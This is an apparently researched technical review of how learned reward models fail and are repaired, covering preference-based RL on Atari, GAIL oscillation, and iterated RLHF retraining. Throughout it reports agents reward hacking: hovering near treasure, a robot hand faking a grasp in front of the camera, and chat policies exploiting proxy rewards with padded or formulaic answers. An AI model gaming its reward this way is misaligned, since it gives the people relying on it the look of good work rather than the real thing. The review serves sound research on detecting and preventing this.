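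In all three failures, the agent over-optimised the predicted reward, which climbed as the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues traced the weakness partly to the timing of predicted rewards. Their reward models generally tracked the true score well over 1,000 steps but more loosely over 25. If a model gives some of the reward for a treasure just before the agent picks it up, the error hardly matters over a long stretch of normal play. But an agent could exploit it by hovering next to the treasure and collecting reward indefinitely.

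Continued comparisons repaired loopholes after the agent had found them, because the judge could mark such behaviour down as soon as it made up a noticeable share of play. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. They also saw temporary episodes in runs with continued feedback, where the game score dropped as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

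The repair took few labels. Going by the published schedule, the judge compared about 53 pairs per round at first and about 5 per round by the end. If an exploit takes up a tenth of the agent's play, roughly one random pair in five contains it, so the judge would still see about one example per round at the end. An exploit that takes up only 1% of play would appear about once every ten rounds, or once every million steps.

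In both papers, the learned reward failed because it was no longer updated with labels on the policy's current behaviour, and fresh labels fixed the problem. The project describes these as human labels, but in these tests they came from a program that read the game's score. The tests show that accurate outside information about the policy's current behaviour can keep a learned reward usable, but not that retraining the reward model helps when the new labels lack that information.

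The frozen test changed two things at once. It stopped the labels and started a new agent that had to learn everything again. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the second change in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using a simulated running robot. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training gave better original agents, but new agents trained on the resulting reward models did worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons had become concentrated on good running, so the reward model gave new agents little guidance. The trend did not clearly appear in their small grid worlds, so it may depend on the task.

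A reward model can therefore be good enough for the policy trained alongside it and still describe the task poorly. Updating the reward model hides this because new labels keep correcting it on the policy's current behavior. Anyone who wants to reuse the reward model needs to test it on a new agent, since the original agent's success is weak evidence that it will work for another.

### When the judges were people

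Ibarz and colleagues also ran experiments with human contractors, in which fresh labels helped less. The contractors made mistakes in 5–10% of comparisons, which mattered little in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Their preferences also differed from the game's score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

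The contractors also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. These agents were stuck in cycles even though people were still labelling their clips. The reward model had learned what the people rewarded, and more labels of the same kind would have reinforced those preferences.

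Human judges can also be fooled. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. This changed the information in each label, which collecting more labels from the old view would not have done.

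### Too little to compare

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained without demonstrations made no progress, even with perfectly accurate comparisons. Most pairs of clips contained no points, so the judge could only call them equal. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, was enough to improve performance significantly in the games where exploration was hard. Too little exploration was the obstacle here, but the learned reward was not wholly responsible, because these games are also hard to explore with the true score as the reward.

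Later work on preference-based reinforcement learning has mostly changed which behaviour the judge sees. *PEBBLE* (2021) has the agent visit a wide variety of states before it receives any feedback, so that the first comparisons are more informative. It also recalculates the rewards of all past experience whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can learn from old trajectories without repeating the earlier reward model's mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues had already recomputed rewards each time they drew old experience for training.

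However, if the program keeps old trajectories, it may use its queries on behaviour that the policy no longer produces. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identified this problem and proposed QPA, which selects queries from recent behaviour instead. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related problem in language models, whose outputs drift away from the data used to train their reward model.

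But asking only about current behaviour can narrow coverage. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, show QPA getting stuck in a navigation task. After four comparisons, QPA and their own method had learned similar reward models, both of which favoured the wrong part of the map. Both runs kept receiving labels, but after 20 comparisons QPA was still in that area, while their method had found a way to the high-reward region.

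PB² trains three agents on one shared reward model. One agent maximises the predicted reward. The other two get a bonus for visiting states that distinguish them from the rest of the group, but only while their predicted return is at least 90% of the first agent's. The judge compares clips from all three, so the reward model also learns about states that the first agent would have ignored.

The averages are less dramatic than the example. In a two-dimensional navigation task, where scores closer to zero are better, PB² scored −211 after 4 comparisons and QPA scored −406. By 10 comparisons QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127, so its early deficit looks more like slow learning than lock-in. In a maze, PB² led by 146 to 111 after 20 comparisons. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the runs varied widely.

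PB² also helps when judges are unreliable. In one walking task, a simulated judge answered at random when two clips were close in quality. PB² reached a return of about 750 with this judge, compared with about 400 for QPA. With a perfect judge, the two methods performed similarly. More varied agents produce pairs of clips that are easier to tell apart, so part of the gain comes from better labels.

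Driss and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble like the one from 2017 could supply the variety by itself. They gave each agent its own reward network and removed the diversity bonus. On the simulated robots this did about as well as QPA. In their navigation example the networks ended up much alike, which is a concern for methods that use disagreement between reward networks to guide exploration. The ensemble did beat QPA at the smallest budgets in the two-dimensional task, scoring −168 against QPA's −285 after six comparisons. *SENIOR* (2025) instead uses a single agent, choosing clips whose movements are easy to tell apart and rewarding exploration near the states that people have preferred.

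## Imitation learning with a reward model that keeps changing

In the Atari experiments, fresh and accurate labels kept the learned reward usable. Adversarial imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, and its reward model is a classifier that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. It gets fresh, accurate labels at every update, because the training program tracks whether each recording came from the expert or the policy. The policy and reward model can still oscillate without converging, because the classifier goes out of date every time the policy improves.

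### A classifier that supplies the reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL. It learns from a few recordings of an expert and never uses the task's own reward. In each round, the policy produces new trajectories, the classifier takes a step towards separating them from the expert's, and the policy takes a step towards behaviour that the classifier attributes to the expert. The reward for an action is −ln p, where p is the classifier's probability that the action, in that situation, came from the policy.

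Suppose the expert takes action A 80% of the time and action B 20%, while the policy does the reverse. The best possible classifier gives A a probability p of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2 of having come from the policy, and gives B 0.8. The rewards, −ln p, are then 1.61 for A and 0.22 for B, so the policy shifts towards A. If the rewards stayed fixed, it would end up taking A every time. If the classifier is retrained to its optimum when the policy takes A 95% of the time, the rewards become 0.61 for A and 1.61 for B, and the policy shifts back towards B. The two rewards are equal only when the policy takes A exactly 80% of the time, and the classifier can then do no better than guess.

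No frozen version of this reward would hold the policy at 80%, so the classifier has to keep learning. Training the two together often works well in practice. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while a policy trained only to predict the expert's actions never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

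### The smallest example

Two numbers are enough to show how the learners can circle. The expert sits at position 0 and the policy at position x. The reward for any position is w times that position, so w is all the reward model has to learn. The policy gains reward by moving in the direction of w. The reward model's training tries to score the expert above the policy, and since the gap between their scores is 0 − wx, it moves w in the direction opposite to x. With step size h,

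x becomes x + hw, and w becomes w − hx.

The solution is x = 0 and w = 0, where the policy matches the expert and the reward favours no direction.

With h = 0.1, suppose x starts at 1 and w at 0. Then w turns negative, which moves the policy towards the expert. The policy reaches the expert after about 16 steps, but by then w is about −1.08, close to its most negative value, so the policy overshoots. w begins to rise only when x is negative, and the policy then returns and overshoots in the other direction. A full cycle takes about 63 steps.

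The distance from the solution also grows. Squaring the two new values and adding them gives

(x + hw)² + (w − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + w²),

because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1 that is only 0.5% per step, but after 100 steps the pair is about 1.64 times as far away as when it started. Smaller steps slow the growth without reversing it.

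Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin analysed essentially this system in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018). They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a classifier trains a program that produces images. GAIL's design is based on GANs. When the two learners update at the same time, their distance from equilibrium grows at every step size. When they take turns, the distance stops growing, but they keep circling the equilibrium. GAIL's learners take turns, so steady circling is the better comparison.

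This is training oscillation, and it happens here with no shortage of exploration and no wrong labels. The policy always knows which direction raises its reward, and the reward model always knows which position is the expert's. More exploration or more labels would change nothing, because the problem lies in how each learner reacts to the other. (Cyclic preferences, where the judge has no consistent favourite, can also cause oscillation, but by a different route.)

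### Damping the reward model

Adding a penalty of ½w² to the reward model's loss fixes the problem in the example. The penalty's gradient is w, so the second update becomes w − hx − hw, and the extra term pulls the reward back towards flat at every step. With h = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by about √0.91, or 0.954, on average. After 100 steps, the distance has shrunk to about 1% of its starting value.

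The result depends on the strength of the penalty, γ, where the penalty is (γ/2)w² and the case above has γ = 1. From the same starting point, γ = 2 brings the distance down to 0.04% after 100 steps, and the pair no longer circles. At γ = 10 the distance is still 37%, because the reward is so weak that the policy hardly moves.

For full-sized networks, Mescheder and colleagues penalised the squared steepness of the classifier's output at the real data. They proved that training with this penalty converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. Their large image models trained stably with the penalty, but without it they quickly collapsed to producing only a few kinds of image. *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to a classifier that helps train a controller for fusion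 plasma. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), a penalty on the classifier's weights, the kind most similar to ½w², appeared to steady training for the real-world experiment.

### Oscillation in simulated robots

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, measured the oscillation on simulated robots and used control theory to reduce it. They added a penalty of (k/2)(D − ½)² to the classifier's training, where D is the classifier's output. The penalty pulls D towards ½, which is equivalent to guessing, much as the penalty in the small example pulls w towards zero.

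The penalty was first tested on GAIL-DAC, a variant of GAIL that reuses old experience, with four expert demonstrations and five runs per task. On Walker2D, the policy's return had swung up and down throughout training, and the penalty cut the range of these swings by more than a factor of three. On Ant, it cut the range about tenfold. Training converged five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on Half-Cheetah. On Reacher, the original method's return kept spiking even after it had matched the expert's, and the penalty removed these spikes.

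They also tested the penalty on plain GAIL. The table gives mean returns ± standard deviations.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | GAIL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,408 ± 110 | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,465 ± 162 | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 |
| Hopper | 2,631 ± 19 | 2,579 ± 85 | 2,636 ± 8 |
| Swimmer | 298 ± 1 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 |
| Walker2D | 2,631 ± 112 | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 |

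Plain GAIL already reached 87% of the expert's return on Ant and at least 95% on the other tasks, so the oscillation did not lower the average return much. The penalty improved consistency more than average return, making the standard deviation five to eleven times smaller on every task except Swimmer.

The theory in the paper is less convincing than the experiments. Luo and colleagues attribute the circling to GAIL's entropy bonus. They prove that with the bonus, training cannot settle on a policy that matches the expert's, because the bonus keeps pushing the policy to be more random than the expert's. But this doesn't show that the bonus causes the circling, and the two-number example circles without one. Ho and Ermon also used the bonus on only one of their nine tasks. The convergence guarantee for C-GAIL covers only a simplified one-step problem in which both learners have a corrective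 term. The policy's term requires the expert's action probabilities, which nobody has in practice, so the experiments used only the classifier's term.

*On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves that, even without a penalty, the alternating updates converge instead of circling in one special case, where the environment is linear and the costs are quadratic.

### Where damping falls short

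*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) searched a wide range of settings for GAIL-style methods and found some that learned very efficiently with no explicit regularization of the classifier. It disputes the conclusion of an earlier comparison, which had tested a single configuration on the same tasks, that these methods need a gradient penalty to perform well.

Damping can even lower the final score. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) trained GAIL on three small arcade games with several restraints on the classifier. They also tested their own method, DAIL, which changes how the classifier's output becomes a reward. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches the expert.

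| Restraint on the classifier | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Spectral normalisation (limits steepness) | 0.32 | 0.80 |

GAIL did best with no restraint on the classifier. Weight decay, which shrinks the classifier's weights, helped DAIL but hurt GAIL overall, raising GAIL's score on one game and lowering it on the other two. These are final scores, so they don't show whether the restraints reduced oscillation. Chirra and colleagues took the settings from the 2021 study, and other settings might have suited these games better.

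DAIL's reward came from an automated search in which a language model proposed formulas. In the game used for the search, this reward brought the policy's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL's reward did and raised the return by 12.5%. The formula keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and gives almost nothing for poor behaviour. When the policy chooses an action about seven times as often as the expert does, which Chirra and colleagues associate with near-random play, GAIL still gives that action 18% of the reward it gives an action both choose equally often. DAIL gives it under 1%. So part of GAIL's instability may come from how it converts the classifier's output into a reward, which damping the classifier doesn't change.

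Steady training also does not prove that a policy is good. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes GAIL training on Klask, a tabletop game with magnetic pegs and a ball. The setup used several stabilising measures, such as freezing the classifier at times depending on its accuracy. Training was steady, and the classifier was right only 55–60% of the time. Accuracy this close to 50% would normally suggest that the policy closely matches the expert, but it can also mean that the classifier is weak. Here the policy played badly. The classifier received single frames without any history, and it had mainly learned that experts stay close to the ball.

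Even a good classifier rewards only resemblance to human examples. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to fix bugs, using a reward from a classifier that compared its fixes with human ones. This reward alone kept the edits small, as human edits are, but did not make more of them correct. When they multiplied the reward by whether the fix passed its tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small.

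### How fast the reward model should learn

Mescheder and colleagues found that making one learner faster does not stop the cycling in the two-number example. If w moves k times as fast as x, then for small steps kx² + w² stays constant, so the circle becomes an ellipse. Without a penalty, there is no best w for a faster reward model to reach, because as long as x is positive, a more negative w always separates the policy from the expert better. With the ½w² penalty, the best w for a given x is −x. If the reward model reaches this value before every policy step, x shrinks by 10% each time and the policy never overshoots.

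Delay makes the circling worse. If the reward model responds to where the policy was five steps earlier, the distance eventually grows about twelvefold every 100 steps. The ½w² penalty makes the pair converge even with this delay.

In practice, a reward model that learns too quickly causes a different problem. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) examines a related method for teaching simulated characters to move. Early in training, the classifier separated expert from policy perfectly and scored everything the policy did as zero, so the rewards didn't show which attempts were better. The rewards also varied widely even after the researchers stopped updating the policy and trained only the classifier.

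Advice conflicts on how fast to train the policy relative to the classifier. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) recommends training the policy about three times as fast as the classifier. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several classifier updates per policy update, and warns that with only one, the classifier falls behind and is open to reward hacking. Both may be right for their own systems, because the balance also depends on the networks' sizes, learning rates and starting points.

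In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) adjusted how often they updated a learned reward model according to the policy's progress. Their policy plays chords to a live melody, and when they rewarded it only for harmony and for following some basic rules, it repeated a few safe chords. They added a reward from a classifier trained to tell the policy's chords from those in real songs. After a warm-up, they updated the classifier only when its recent rewards to the policy averaged above 1.0, which corresponds to giving the policy's chords about a 63% chance of being real. The classifier received 67 updates in total, compared with 1,000 for the policy. A measure of variety was 26.6, up from 20.8 for a policy trained without the classifier and close to the 27.9 of real songs, and harmony was slightly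 better. This comparison shows the value of adding the classifier more than the value of the update schedule.

Freezing the classifier gives the policy a fixed reward, but it brings back the over-optimisation seen in the Atari games. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained smaller language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a classifier that scored the teacher's answers above the student's. When the classifier was frozen, the student began reward hacking after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the classifier kept learning.

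This stability still depended on the student and the classifier being well matched. For a student with 7 billion parameters, skipping the classifier's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 that ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers achieved. Using a stronger reward model did not produce a better student. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 47.8 when paired with a 7-billion-parameter classifier, compared with 48.9 when paired with one its own size. These differences are small.

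## Chat models whose reward model is retrained over several rounds

Developers of chat models usually freeze the reward model while the policy trains, then retrain it between rounds on judgements of the policy's latest answers. In experiments with four such rounds, over-optimisation decreased with each round. But a policy that went badly wrong early often failed to recover, even though its answers kept receiving accurate labels.

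### Over-optimising a fixed reward model

A single round resembles the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which measured how the true reward changes as a policy trains against a frozen reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judge, and its "gold" scores counted as the true reward. Gao and colleagues used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained other reward models, called proxies, on these labels and optimised against them. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

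They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-n selection leaves the policy alone, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.) The gain in true reward over the starting policy followed

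- d(a − b ln d) under reinforcement learning
- d(a − bd) under best-of-n selection.

The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly that rise turns into a fall. If, for illustration, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain under reinforcement learning peaks at about 1.36 when d is near 2.7 and returns to zero near 7.4, where the policy is no better than before training. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at 0.5 when d = 1 and returns to zero at d = 2. The real constants differed between the two methods, but best-of-n still improved and then degraded the answers at a lower KL than reinforcement learning did.

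Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different faults in the proxy. Random noise in the proxy's scores makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy's score, which lowers a. Under simple assumptions, noise alone would never make the true reward fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller b.

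They also found that the true reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which gives some reason to study the problem in small models. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but didn't change the true reward at any given KL, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy earns high proxy scores on new prompts too. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that the problem is the proxy score itself, which is not quite the right measure.

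Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve, but the formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that d(a − b ln d) also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. However, a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, for an idealised model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL. The sensible KL limit therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by about 40%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, √ln M explained about 95% to 99% of the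 variation in peak true reward, although ln M without the square root explained nearly as much.

Aouad and colleagues' proof assumes that whoever picked the pairs knew nothing about which answers were good. Retraining breaks this assumption, because earlier judgements have already shaped the policy that produces each new batch of pairs. The limit may therefore not hold when the reward model is retrained, a case they leave to future work.

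### What the curve predicts for several rounds

Gao and colleagues also worked out what retraining ought to achieve. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is

d(a − b ln d + b ln k),

which is b × d × ln k more than a single round would give over the same distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, four rounds of 2.7 each bring a total gain of about 5.4, four times the peak of one round. In effect the policy climbs the same hill four times, each time from where it last stopped.

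By the same arithmetic, if each round runs to a distance of 10, well past the point where the gain returns to zero, each round loses about 1.5 and four rounds lose about 6. Retraining the reward model multiplies the gain or loss from a single round, so it helps only if each round stops before its gain becomes a loss. The formula's weakest assumption turned out to be that the policy starts every round as able to learn as it was in the first.

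### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop for four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a set of 52,000 instructions for simulated feedback experiments. In each round, the latest 410-million-parameter policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. They fitted a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model to these choices, starting from the same checkpoint every round, and then trained the policy on the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds and scored the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions.

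The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.0001, so moving 200 nats from the reference reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02. A penalty this weak makes over-optimisation easy to see, but also more severe than a careful developer would allow.

Wolf and colleagues varied three choices that any such loop has to make.

| Choice in each round | Options | Outcome by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only; an equal sample from every round; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best; sampling was slightly ahead of newest only |
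| Reward models | Newest only; mean score of all; lowest score of any; one model with averaged weights | No clear winner among the small proxies |
| Starting policy | Base policy; a mix of the previous round's start and end; previous round's final policy | The base policy was best; the previous round's final policy was worst |

The base policy here is a model fine-tuned on example answers, before any reinforcement learning.

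With pooled data and a restart from the base policy, the gap between the proxy score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached a higher gold score at the same KL. The gains shrank over the rounds, with little further improvement after the third, and some over-optimisation remained in every version. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough, most quickly in the first round.

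The data options help show why retraining worked. The first proxy and the fourth round's newest-only proxy were each trained on 1,000 comparisons. Beyond about 200 nats, gold scores were negative for policies trained against the first proxy but stayed positive for those trained against the fourth-round proxy. Because both proxies used the same number of comparisons, the improvement must have come from judging answers that a trained policy had written.

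Pooling comparisons from all rounds brought a further gain, mainly between 50 and 200 nats, but it also meant that by the fourth round the proxy was trained on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Training on 250 comparisons from each round, 1,000 in total, worked only slightly better than training on the newest 1,000. The pooled proxy therefore probably benefited more from the extra data than from the inclusion of earlier behaviour. Gao and colleagues had found that their proxies barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Their models were different, but a similar threshold could explain part of the gain from pooling.

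Combining reward models was meant to carry over the same information without training on an ever larger dataset. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found only a limited benefit from averaging scores against a fixed reward. Wolf and colleagues largely reused that paper's setup and also found that averaging did little. With proxies of 160 million parameters, however, taking either the mean or the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. Taking the lowest score is more cautious, because an answer earns a high reward only if every proxy rates it highly.

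### Policies that could not recover

Policies did worst when each round started from the previous round's policy, which is the arrangement the formula for k rounds describes. The policy over-optimised for a second time in round two, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. A version that sampled preference data in the same way but restarted from the base policy each round improved in every round.

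The compromise was to start each round from a mix of the previous round's initial and final policy weights. Results improved steadily on average, especially with larger proxy reward models, but did not match those of the base policy. The method also could not recover the individual runs that had over-optimised most severely.

This is lock-in because the bad behaviour persisted through two more rounds with fresh, accurate labels, even though the restarted policies found better behaviour. But two rounds is a short test, and the policy might still have abandoned the bad behaviour in a much longer run.

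Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which leaves a policy few chances to sample a better answer. The loss of variety also harms the next reward model, because comparing two nearly identical answers provides little information.

Keeping some of the old comparisons didn't solve this, possibly because of how the experiment formed its pairs. Both answers in a pair came from the same policy, so no pair compared a degraded answer with one from the base policy. Suppose the gold model gives two base answers 3 and 4, and two degraded answers 0 and 1. A proxy that scores the base answers 0 and 1 and the degraded ones 5 and 6 has the same Bradley–Terry loss as a correct proxy, because the gap within each pair is still 1. A real proxy may still rank the base answers higher by generalising from features that the answers share, but the loss doesn't penalise it for failing to.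 Pairing answers from different rounds would supply the missing comparison.

The feedback loop may not account for all of the lock-in, because a policy with almost no variety could stay stuck even under a perfect reward. Training one of the stuck policies directly on the gold score would separate the two causes. If the policy recovered, the learned reward had been keeping it stuck; if it didn't, the policy had lost its variety in the first round or two, and retraining the reward model had failed to restore it.

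Restarting from the base policy works because only the data pass from one round to the next. The next reward model learns from the over-optimised answers to score such answers lower, and the next policy still has the variety it needs to produce different ones. The drawback is that every round repeats the same optimisation and cannot build on the last policy's progress.

This is compatible with the Atari results, where new agents did badly when trained on reward models frozen at the end of another agent's training. Those agents started from scratch, whereas the base policy here can already write reasonable answers, and the proxy's pooled training data includes comparisons of exactly those answers.

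### The same loop in a live product

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop that Meta ran on chat characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions of the model, refreshing the preference data as it went. It fine-tuned each version from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, which avoided the riskiest option in the AlpacaFarm experiments. The team aimed to increase engagement, which it measured in week-long trials on random groups of users. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased it.

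Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from ordinary users, the reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Use fell by 2.9% among people who used the characters at all. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had over-optimised a reward model that was reliable only near its training data.

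They have since aimed for a win rate of about 60% and treated anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions increased engagement again. One failure and three successes are too few to establish that 65% is the right limit, but the disagreement between the two sets of prompts was a useful warning sign, and a team can check for it before release. The bad version did not make later versions worse, which fits the AlpacaFarm finding about restarts, although the team changed its procedure at the same time.

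### Repairs made while the policy trains

If the reward model is retrained only at the end of each round, the policy has time to exploit the reward model's errors. Several methods from 2026 intervene before the round ends.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update part of the reward model after every policy update. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as well as the text of its answer. Hidden states are the numbers a network computes internally, and they change as the policy changes. To update the reward model without collecting new labels, R2M takes a group of answers to the same prompt, treats the highest-scoring one as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, and trains the reward model's final layers on that pair. A second loss term widens the differences between scores within the group.

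Adding R2M to RLOO, a common policy-gradient method, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. This benchmark uses a language model to judge answers against those of a reference model, with a correction for length. On a summarisation task, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another.

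The hidden states seem to improve the results. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the AlpacaEval score dropped to 25.4%, below plain RLOO. Retraining the scoring layer on its own rankings, without hidden states, helped a little in dialogue (31.0%) but cut the summarisation win rate to 66.9%.

However, R2M adds no new outside signal to the loop. If the reward model overrates answers with a particular flaw, the flawed answer becomes the winner of its pair, and the update strengthens the mistake. The method can refine judgements that are mostly right and adapt them as the policy changes, but it can't detect wrong ones. The accuracy test used answers from a standard dataset, where such mistakes may be rarer than among answers from a policy that has been trained against the reward model for a long time.

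*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynalize, a method that leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to reward, and writes at most one new penalty. Another model checks every answer against the current list of penalties, and each penalty that applies lowers the score by 0.5 points. Dynalize removes a penalty when the policy stops triggering it.

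Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks. They estimated the true reward on each task with an outside benchmark. In the table, "late" means the average over steps 150 to 200.

| Task and measure | Reward model only | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling: best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling: late benchmark score | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Counselling: late reward-model score | 1.00 | 0.92 |
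| Creative writing: best benchmark score | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Creative writing: late benchmark score | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Creative writing: late reward-model score | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell from its peak. Some of the habits that caused this were strange. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty for it was added to the list.

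The language model that wrote the penalties was also the counselling benchmark's main judge, which could have inflated the method's scores. However, the late gap was equally large under a different judge, Kimi K3 (4.05 against 3.59). Dynalize did not fully prevent the decline, since its late scores were also slightly below its best ones. It can act only on habits that already appear in several answers and that the second model recognises as bad.

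Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the policy's training instead of its reward. They found that the reward model tends to be more accurate where the training gradient is small, and added a term that steers the policy towards such regions. This raised the policy's win rate as judged by a GPT model. They also found that resetting the KL penalty's reference during training leads to regions where the reward is more accurate. This seems to conflict with the AlpacaFarm result, in which continuing from the last policy did worst. The results may differ because of how much the policy had over-optimised before the reset, since a reset can preserve the damage from over-optimisation.

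### Fixed errors and moving errors

Within a round, a retrained reward model behaves much like the fixed proxy of 2022, but this similarity ends when the next round begins. During each round, the true reward rises and then falls, and it is possible to stop training near the peak.

Retraining a reward model on new data changes its errors, so the distance a policy could safely move from its starting point in one round may be wrong for the next, and a list of known exploits goes out of date. If the reward model is fixed, a developer can measure once how quality changes with that distance, using a limited number of independent checks, and then choose a limit that stays about right for that reward model and training method. If the policy goes past the limit, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint.

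Baldo and colleagues tried to repair their counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the better answer had a high score and no penalties, and the worse one triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a policy from the start on the new reward model. Its benchmark score rose and fell much as before, but the exploits were mostly different. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on test data, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so the usual check did not reveal that the weaknesses had changed.

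This was a single round of retraining, with labels that came partly from the old reward model's scores. Those labels could correct the listed habits but held no new information about anything else. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, where the gold model labeled every new pair, the errors both shifted and shrank from round to round.

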